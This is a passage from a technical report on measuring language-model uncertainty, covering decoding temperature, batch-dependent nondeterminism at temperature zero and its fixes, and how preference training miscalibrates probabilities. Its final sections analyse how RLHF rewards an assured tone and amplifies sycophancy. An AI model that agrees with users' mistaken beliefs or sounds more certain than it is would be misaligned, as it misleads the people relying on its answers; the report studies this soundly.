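*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) goes further and argues that temperature mainly changes how much responses vary, without affecting the structure or comparability of the scores. It didn't test this with a temperature sweep, since each extra setting would have required another 685,000 generations. The claim is plausible for moderate changes in temperature, but it can't hold in general, as the example of the two questions that swap places shows.

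The estimate has to account for the decoding rule because the chance of a right answer depends on both the model and the rule. This holds even though the objection is right that decoding adds nothing to what the model does or doesn't know. In the three-token example, if A is correct, the model is right every time under greedy decoding, 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 47 per cent at temperature 2. If B is correct, the figures are 0, 30 and 33 per cent. Over a large dataset such shifts partly cancel, which may be one reason why averages look so stable, but they don't cancel for a patient or a customer who asks a single question.

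Greedy decoding makes the output predictable without making it any more likely to be true, and it hides the spread that sampling would have exposed. Taparia and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 3 27B is asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoon. Greedy decoding always produces the correct answer, John Astin, while sampling sometimes produces Ted Cassidy. Greedy decoding helps in this case, but when the most probable answer is wrong, it removes the disagreement between samples that might have warned the user.

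There is also no obviously neutral temperature for measurement. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested fixed temperatures and found a trade-off between accuracy and what it calls calibration, though it measures this by AUROC, which makes it discrimination in this report's terms. It warns that a higher temperature can seem more beneficial than it is when researchers look only at the uncertainty score. There is a case for using a temperature of 1 by default, since it leaves the model's probabilities as training left them, but that only helps if those probabilities are meaningful.

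A semantic entropy of 0.6 is useless without the decoding rule, the number of samples and the order of any truncation, just as a temperature of 30 is useless without the unit. But unlike a Fahrenheit reading, which converts exactly to Celsius, a score taken under one decoding rule often can't be converted to another without running the model again. Anyone who changes the rule therefore has to reset the threshold using labelled answers. Users can't always choose the rule, because some providers have removed the sampling settings, and even greedy decoding can return different answers to the same request on a busy server.

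## Why identical requests give different answers at temperature zero

A model can return different text for the same prompt at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding makes no random draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o's text varied across the ten runs for every question, and its final answer stayed the same for only half of them.

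*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports large differences between runs, which it calls non-determinism. For example, the best of 128 runs of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics scored 13.4 points higher than the worst. But these runs used temperature 1, so the differences come from deliberate random sampling.

Atil and colleagues used hosted models, so they could only guess at the cause. Their one clue was that Llama 3 8B gave the same output every time when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations. Later work traced the problem to the way servers group requests. This is numerical nondeterminism, meaning differences in output that come from rounding and the order of computation while the prompt, model and settings stay the same.

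### How rounding turns into different text

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, gives the explanation that most later papers build on. It starts with floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. If the computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. When Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, he got 102 different totals, although their exact sum is zero.

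A language model computes sums of thousands of products at every layer. The GPU programs that do this, called kernels, choose the order of addition for speed. When a server processes many requests together, a kernel can give each sum to a single core. When there are few requests, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each long sum into pieces, adds up each piece on a separate core and then combines the partial totals. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

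Serving software makes other choices based on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the software chooses how to combine results across GPUs based on the amount of data in the batch. A request's rounding can also depend on how much of its prompt the server already holds in memory from earlier requests.

He's term for the missing property is batch invariance. Write $F(x; B)$ for the output that a server returns for prompt $x$ when it processes it in batch $B$, with the model and settings fixed. The server is batch-invariant if

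$$F(x; B) = F(x; B') \quad \text{for all batches } B, B'$$

Standard kernels fail this test. He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The example is deliberately extreme, because each sum had 4,096 terms of up to a million, but mathematically the other rows should have made no difference.

Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Users can't see or control this, so the output seems to vary for no reason.

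Most of these differences are too small to change a word. They matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. If only two tokens are in play, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes $p$ by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A logit shift of $\delta = 0.1$ moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025 but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four kinds of GPU. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other requests and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each position. About 90 per cent of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1 per cent moved by 5 points. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but only probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably.

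*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word, so it chose a different word in each run, and the two answers differed from that point on.

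After a flip, later tokens differ because the model is continuing a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 chat requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server with other traffic. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they rarely matched again. Outputs can diverge much sooner. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size for three models, and 25 per cent of the outputs had diverged by token 20. Khatri's prompts were mostly raw film reviews and text messages, which can be continued in many ways, and that may explain the earlier divergence.

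The number format affects how often this happens. BF16, the 16-bit format that most models run in, stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, while FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. Khatri found that changing the batch size disturbed the models' internal values about eight times less in FP16 than in BF16, as expected from three extra bits ($2^3 = 8$). In FP32, no output diverged. Findings differ on how batch size affects the amount of variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches and Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, while in Khatri's data the rounding errors changed from one batch size to another as if at random.

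### Why concurrent threads are not the cause

A common explanation is that the thousands of threads running at once on a GPU finish in an unpredictable order and add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order of addition changes from run to run.

He accepts that this can happen, but it requires an operation called an atomic add, which lets many cores update one total in whatever order they arrive. The forward pass of a typical language model (the computation that produces the next token) contains no atomic adds, because kernel designers have found equally fast methods with a fixed order. As a check, He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. The test involved plenty of concurrency and rounding, so the results should have varied if the common account were right.

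The same batch always gives the same results, so identical requests get different answers because they are processed in different batches. Processors other than GPUs should therefore have the problem too. The usual remedies don't address this cause. Fixing the random seed has no effect because greedy decoding makes no random draws. When Khatri turned on the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, batch size still changed the output, because that mode fixes the order of addition only for a given batch shape.

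*The Token Not Taken* (2026) adopts He's explanation and calls the older one incomplete. Yuan and colleagues still give the older explanation, and a passage that He quotes as an example of it appears word for word in their paper. Their measurements don't depend on that explanation, though, since they compared different batch sizes and hardware.

### Expert routing

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token only to the few that score highest for it. A rounding error that slightly changes a score can therefore switch a token to a different expert, which is a much bigger change than the error itself.

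Near-ties between experts are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected in two models, and found that it was below 0.1 nats in 62 to 79 per cent of routing decisions. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that flipped routing decisions make training runs drift apart after the smallest rounding difference, while a comparable model without experts was far more stable.

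The evidence is mixed on whether experts make a finished model's output less consistent. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, the output of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B changed on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, compared with 484 for Llama 3.1 70B, which has no experts. But Llama failed more often in a stricter test that compared the first 16 log-probabilities bit by bit under many different batches.

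Some mixture-of-experts systems have another dependence on the batch that has nothing to do with rounding. They cap the number of tokens an expert will take. In the version that *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) implements, the cap is

$$\text{cap} = \left\lfloor \gamma\,\frac{N k}{E} \right\rfloor$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ the number of experts per token, $E$ the number of experts and $\gamma$ a chosen factor. Each expert keeps its highest-scoring tokens up to the cap and drops the rest. So a stranger's request can push a user's token out of an expert, and *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes this as an information leak between users. Dropping isn't necessarily rare. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) commonly saw about 15 per cent of tokens dropped with 16 to 32 experts. Perfect arithmetic wouldn't help here, because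 the output really does depend on the other requests. A server without a cap avoids the problem.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Horace He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large mixture-of-experts model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the answer gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further at later tokens. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

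The measures from the first section give very different readings of these answers:

| Measure | Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, by exact text | 0.078 | 1 |
| Entropy over whole texts | between 2.55 and 4.38 nats | 0 |
| Entropy over the two birthplaces | 0.047 nats | 0 |
| The same, if Queens counts as New York City | 0 | 0 |

Exact-match agreement is 7.8 per cent, and the chance that two randomly chosen answers match can't be higher than that. The entropy over texts is a range because He gives only the number of texts and the size of the largest group. Taken at face value, both figures suggest that the model is very unsure what to write. But the entropy at the split is close to zero, and neither version is false, since Queens is part of New York City. Semantic entropy is 0.047 if the grouping step separates the two versions and 0 if it merges them.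 The two-way test of Kuhn and colleagues would probably separate them, because being born in Queens implies being born in New York City, but not the reverse.

These numbers don't measure the model's own uncertainty about token 103. Rounding could flip that token only if the two options were nearly tied. If each had a probability of about one half, the next-token entropy would be about 0.69 nats, roughly fifteen times the entropy of the observed split. The 992-to-8 count reflects the server's loads at the time, and traffic on a different day might have given 700 to 300.

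Repeated greedy runs can still serve as a warning, because they can differ only where the model's top choices for the next token were nearly tied. In tests with worked examples in the prompt, Atil and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a model's accuracy and how often its ten final answers agreed. But someone has to compare the meanings of the outputs to tell a near-tie between two wordings from a near-tie between a right answer and a wrong one.

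### How much the score can move

In the Feynman example, the noise changed the wording but not the facts. Yuan and colleagues tested whether it can also change accuracy. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before answering. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

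| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the largest figure as a variation of up to 9 per cent, which understates it. For twelve scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart. With 30 problems, that means a difference of at least six problems, or 20 points, between configurations that most papers wouldn't report.

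Reasoning models are affected more, partly because their answers are much longer and so pass through more near-ties. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip is 1 per cent over 100 tokens, 10 per cent over 1,000 and 95 per cent over 30,000. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models. An early flip can also lead to a different line of argument, which may be far longer or may fail. On AIME, the standard deviation of answer length across configurations averaged about 9,200 tokens for the first model in the table, against about 210 for Qwen2.5. On MATH500, over 90 per cent of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

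On easier questions, the noise rarely changes the final answer. In Xin and colleagues' test, Qwen3-30B-A3B changed its text on 790 problems but its final answer on only 33 of them. Its accuracy was 93.7, 93.9 and 94.0 per cent at the three loads. The noise is therefore harmless when comparing models on a large and fairly easy benchmark, but not for someone relying on one of those 33 answers.

### Separating sampling noise from system noise

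When a model samples at a temperature above zero, its answers vary for both reasons at once. The law of total variance separates them. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S$ stand for everything about the system that affects rounding, such as the batch and the hardware. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)\bigr]}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_S\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\bigr)}_{\text{system noise}}$$

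The sampling term is the average variance with the system held fixed. The system term is how much the expected accuracy, $\mu(x)$ from the first section, varies as the system changes.

Suppose the right and wrong options for a one-token answer each have a probability near 0.5, and server load moves the right one between 0.475 and 0.525. Only about 1 per cent of the probabilities in Fu and colleagues' data swung by as much as these 5 points. At temperature 1, the system term is at most $0.025^2 = 0.000625$ and the total variance is about 0.25, so system noise accounts for at most about a quarter of one per cent of the variance.

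Under greedy decoding, the sampling term is zero. If the right option has the highest probability at half of the loads, the model is right half the time, so the variance is again 0.25, and all of it is system noise. The arithmetic errors are the same as under sampling, but greedy decoding turns a small shift in probability into a complete change of answer.

If getting each of the 30 AIME problems right were a fair coin toss, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points from run to run. Yuan and colleagues measured 9.15 points under greedy decoding, about the most variation that deliberate sampling could be expected to produce on that test.

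System noise is negligible, then, when a model samples at an ordinary temperature and the estimate uses a modest number of samples. If all $n$ samples share one system state, averaging divides the sampling term by $n$ and leaves the system term alone:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)\bigr] + \text{Var}_S\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\bigr)$$

In the example, the two terms become equal at about 400 samples. Sampled agreement and semantic entropy typically use around ten samples, so someone who computes them at temperature 1 can usually ignore variation caused by the server.

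Yuan and colleagues are more worried about sampling. They sampled at temperature 0.7 and averaged up to 64 runs per configuration. The averages still differed across six configurations, which they attribute largely to numerical precision. But the largest standard deviation they report on AIME with 64 runs is 0.88 points, and independent sampling noise alone could produce up to 1.1 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the spread was larger in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16 (0.37). These figures don't show that hardware changed the expected accuracy.

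Log-probabilities change between runs even when the text doesn't. In the "know" and "have" example, the log-probability of "know" fell by 0.06 between runs. A score near a threshold can therefore fall on either side of it. Scoring a saved answer with different software also changes its log-probabilities. When Xin and colleagues had a training program recompute the log-probabilities of answers that an ordinary server had generated, the two values matched exactly for only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of the tokens, depending on the training step.

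### Classifiers that read the model's activations

Some estimators use a probe, a small classifier whose input is the network's internal activations rather than its text or probabilities. Probes might be sensitive to rounding, since it changes the activations directly.

Khatri trained 768 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each under one batch size and number format, then ran them under the others and counted how many individual predictions changed. The rate was 0.076 per cent for probes that read the last token of the prompt and 2.8 per cent for probes that read the twentieth generated token. For the twentieth-token probes, 0.15 per cent of predictions changed where the two runs had produced the same tokens, and 12.9 per cent changed where the text had diverged. In FP32, with only the batch size varying, no predictions changed in 201,960 comparisons.

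So rounding directly changed few of the probes' verdicts, and most of the changed verdicts came from changed text. A probe's verdict usually has a wider margin than the model's choice of token. The same change of batch size in BF16 flipped 0.14 per cent of verdicts at the prompt and 2.1 per cent of first tokens.

The change in accuracy understated how many verdicts changed, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average, while the share of verdicts that changed was nine times as large. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points.

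This is encouraging for estimators that read the prompt before the model answers, but the probes were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, rather than to predict whether an answer was right. Predicting correctness is harder and has more cases close to the boundary, so more verdicts would probably change. The batches were also small, at 4 to 16 requests.

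### What it costs to remove the noise

The most direct fix is to write kernels that always add in the same order. Horace He did this for the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention was the hardest, because the length of the sum grows with the text. His kernel splits the sum into pieces of a fixed size and lets the number of pieces vary. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

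On one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel. He put the loss of speed in matrix multiplication at about 20 per cent. Gond and colleagues measured a peak speed 63 per cent lower for the same kernels on a different GPU, so the slowdown evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, adopted the approach within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent. In 50 trials of a test using prompts with shared openings, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The slowdown affects everyone who shares the server. In Gond and colleagues' test, eleven requests together ran at 931 tokens per second,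 but at only 415 when one of them needed deterministic output.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids that. It works in these steps:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It processes those tokens again in a batch of fixed shape, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's own token at that point, and throws the rest away.
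4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass and carries on.

Checking adds little overhead because the server can process known tokens in parallel, and more than half of the requests needed no correction. The server skips the check for requests that don't require determinism. When 2 per cent of requests required it, the median response time rose by 3 per cent.

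Newer systems have reduced the overhead further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the inconsistency comes from switching between them, so Detent fixes the few values that determine which kernel runs. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) leave the kernels unchanged and keep the batch shape constant, the first by padding and the second by fixing the layout. This works because most kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

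| Fix | What it changes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Same order of addition at every batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (2025) | The same, with faster kernels | 34% slower on average |
| LLM-42 | Checks tokens and redoes mismatches | 3% slower with 2% of requests deterministic |
| Detent | Fixes the choice of kernel | 4–17% slower per token |
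| BlockLock | Fixes the shape of the batch | 5–7% slower |
| FP32 | More digits in every calculation | Double the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | FP32 calculation, weights stored in 16 bits | 34% less memory than FP32 |

Each row comes from a different test, so the figures are only a rough guide, but Xin and colleagues compared several systems directly. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes, though the worst cases came from overloaded servers with growing queues. LLM-42 was 15 to 20 per cent slower than Detent even when only 2 per cent of its requests were deterministic.

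Unlike the other methods, FP32 leaves the order of addition free to vary but makes the resulting errors so small that they rarely flip a token. LayerCast, a version Yuan and colleagues designed to use less memory, still let up to 3.4 per cent of answers diverge. FP32 also works across different hardware, whereas Detent guarantees identical output only within a single deployment, with the same type and number of GPUs and the same software.

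*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explores fine-tuning a model so that its top token leads by a wider margin. This looks counterproductive for measuring uncertainty, because it would make the output more consistent by changing the probabilities that most estimators rely on.

### The case against determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against removing this variation because deterministic inference "kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty. They say that reducing a model's distribution over answers to one answer per prompt hides what an evaluator most needs to see. They report that single greedy runs miss rare but dangerous outputs, make models look more robust to rewording than they are, and remove the benefit of sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote.

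They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different answers stay the same, even though individual answers vary. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same. They would prioritize the last two over the first.

Joshi and colleagues are right that greedy decoding hides the spread that sampling would show. But their objection is to running a model once at temperature zero, and it has little force against batch-invariant kernels, which work just as well with sampling. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, so an evaluator can reproduce an answer by reusing its seed and get different answers by changing it. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 and reproduced every one exactly under different batches. An evaluator with such a server can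 draw a hundred varied answers and rule out the server as a cause of the variation. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from system noise at the start of their paper, and their evidence concerns the loss of deliberate sampling.

Their warning does apply to anyone who treats a stable answer as a confident one. In their example, a recipe calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. On an ordinary server, the answer may switch between the two. A batch-invariant server would return "eggs" every time, but the two probabilities would still be nearly equal. Similarly, changing the kernels in He's experiment raised the number of matching Feynman biographies from 78 to 1,000 without giving the model any more information about Feynman.

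## Why training on preferences separates probability from correctness

Even when the decoding rule and the server's arithmetic are held constant, a model's probabilities still depend on its training. A base model's probabilities often match the share of its answers that are correct. Preference training then changes those probabilities in proportion to a reward, and a short calculation shows how much they can change.

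### Why next-token training favours calibrated probabilities

Pretraining penalises a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model puts probability $p$ on its top answer across a set of questions, and that answer is right for a share $q$ of them. Treating all other answers as one alternative, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

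This is lowest when $p = q$, that is, when the model is calibrated.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) build their explanation on this fact in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. In their example, a model is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but gets only 60 per cent of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent on all of them would reduce its loss from 0.696 to 0.673, even though it would know no more about any single question. They argue that a training process that minimises this loss should make such an easy improvement.

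The argument has to cover whole answers, so Nakkiran and colleagues use sampled agreement, the share of the largest group of equivalent answers, as the confidence. The correction then multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor $e^{\tau}$ and rescales:

$$\tilde{p}(s \mid x) \propto p(s \mid x)\,e^{\tau\,\mathbf{1}(s \,\in\, \text{largest group})}$$

In the example the factor is 0.643. It turns 0.7 into 0.45, leaves the other 0.3 alone, and rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.4.

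A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss, where $\tau$ may depend on the model's confidence. That equivalence is proved, but the rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved. It also assumes that this correction is easy to learn, which depends on whether the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers will be distributed. A model can probably do this when asked for the capital of France, but it usually can't for a long mathematics problem, because the answer depends on working it hasn't done yet.

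This kind of calibration is measured against text like the training data, and that text is sometimes false. So Nakkiran and colleagues would expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Where calibration held and where it broke

The theory predicts calibration only for base models that answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on base and instruct (post-trained) versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They prompted the models with five worked examples to answer in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with chain-of-thought (written reasoning before the answer).

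For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the largest group was right. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE across more than 650 evaluations.

| Version | Answer style | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain-of-thought | Underconfident on mathematics |
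| Instruct | Word, phrase or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruct | Chain-of-thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only the base models that answered without chain-of-thought were reliably calibrated. Among these, size made little difference to calibration, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. More capable models were more accurate but no better calibrated.

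Base models were underconfident when they used chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often made up much less than the whole sample. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself does not explain the underconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They trained small add-on weights for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where this prediction was accurate, the model was also well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The test covered only fifteen combinations of model and style, so it supports the mechanism but does not establish it.

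Comparing base and instruct versions can't show which part of post-training worsens calibration. A narrower test used three models from the Mistral 7B family. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the version further trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss and DPO doesn't, but the test covered only one family of models.

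### What the KL penalty does to the probabilities

RLHF replaces the log loss with a reward $r(x, s)$, a number that says how good an answer $s$ to a question $x$ is. Chasing the reward alone could lead a model into gibberish that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In the standard formulation, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

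$$\sum_s \pi(s \mid x)\,r(x,s) \;-\; \beta \sum_s \pi(s \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)}$$

The starting model is $\pi_0$. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from $\pi_0$, so a small $\beta$ lets the model move further.

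*EXACT* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition, differentiate with respect to $\pi(s \mid x)$ and set the result to zero:

$$r(x,s) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the logarithm gives $\log\pi = \log\pi_0 + r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. Taking exponentials and rescaling,

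$$\pi^*(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(s \mid x)\,e^{r(x,s)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. DPO aims at the same distribution.

This has the same form as the correction in the calibration argument, an old probability multiplied by an exponential and rescaled. Under log loss, the useful exponent is the one that makes confidence match accuracy, so it is zero once they match. The exponent in RLHF is instead the reward divided by $\beta$, which shifts the probabilities even if they were perfect at the start.

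### A reward for being right

Suppose a calibrated starting model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If each answer's reward equals its chance of being right, the reward adds no information that the model lacked. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are $0.6\,e^{6}$ and $0.4\,e^{4}$, a ratio of $1.5\,e^{2} \approx 11.1$, so the first answer's probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.92.

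The model is still right 60 per cent of the time. Ten samples that used to split about six to four now split about nine to one, and semantic entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.29. Taken at face value, both scores indicate that the model has become much more certain, but nothing about the question has changed.

From the developer's side, the training worked. Sampling from the old probabilities gives the right answer 52 per cent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and sampling from the new ones gives it 58 per cent of the time, close to the maximum of 60. The reward depends on how often the model chooses the better answer, not on whether it reports how much better that answer is.

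For any question with two answers, if $p$ is the starting probability of one of them, the new log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

Both terms grow with $p$, so the order of the questions is unchanged:

| Chance that the answer is right | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.917 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 |
| 0.8 | 0.9994 |
| 0.9 | 0.99996 |

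The scores are no longer calibrated, but they still separate correct answers from incorrect ones as well as before, so someone with labelled answers could map 0.917 back to 0.6. In practice the upper end of the table would be hard to use, since estimating a score in that range from ten samples would nearly always give 1.

Even with this well-behaved reward, training reliably preserves the order of probabilities only between questions with the same pattern of alternatives. The temperature example included a question with one answer at 0.55 and nine at 0.05 each. Training raises the top answer to 0.995, above the 0.917 of the answer that is right 60 per cent of the time. The nine other answers have low rewards as well as low probabilities, so their probabilities fall almost to zero.

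### A bonus for an assured tone

Now suppose the reward also includes a bonus of 0.25 for an assured tone. A question has two answers, one assured and one hedged, each with a starting probability of 0.5 and each right half the time. The assured answer's reward is 0.75 and the hedged answer's is 0.5, so the odds in favor of the assured answer become $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$ and its probability rises to about 0.924.

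With the bonus, an answer that is right half the time scores higher than one that is right 60 per cent of the time, which got 0.917 without a bonus. The scores are therefore in the wrong order as well as miscalibrated. Rescaling them cannot correct the order, because it keeps higher scores higher.

A bonus can also make the model less accurate. If the flat answer is right 45 per cent of the time and the hedged one 55 per cent, the flat answer still ends up with a probability of 0.79. Greedy decoding would then always give the answer that is more often wrong.

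Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. They study the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their theorem covers any trait $g(s)$ of an answer, such as its tone. In the notation used here, the trait's average level changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

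Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the starting model's answers. For a trait that is either present or absent, the change also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model shows it. Other things equal, the change is smaller for traits that are almost always or almost never present and largest when the starting model is split. Unfortunately, that is also when a user most needs an estimate of the starting model's uncertainty.

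A good objection to the tone example is that a model can usually state either answer flatly or with a hedge. If it hedges both equally often, the bonus raises the probability of the flat version of each, and the odds between the answers stay at one to one. Estimators that group answers by meaning would be unaffected, although the log-probability of the flat strings would still rise.

The example is therefore an extreme case, in which tone and answer are completely tied. If one answer is stated flatly nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, the first ends up with a probability of 0.84, which still ranks the coin toss above answers that are right up to about 57 per cent of the time. This could happen when most texts state a popular misconception flatly, while the correct answer comes with qualifications.

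### Evidence that raters and reward models favour confident wording

Nobody has to add a tone bonus on purpose. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ is

$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

On this scale, a gap of 0.25 means raters pick the assured version 56 per cent of the time when all else is equal. With $\beta = 0.1$, that slight preference multiplies the model's odds of producing the assured version by twelve.

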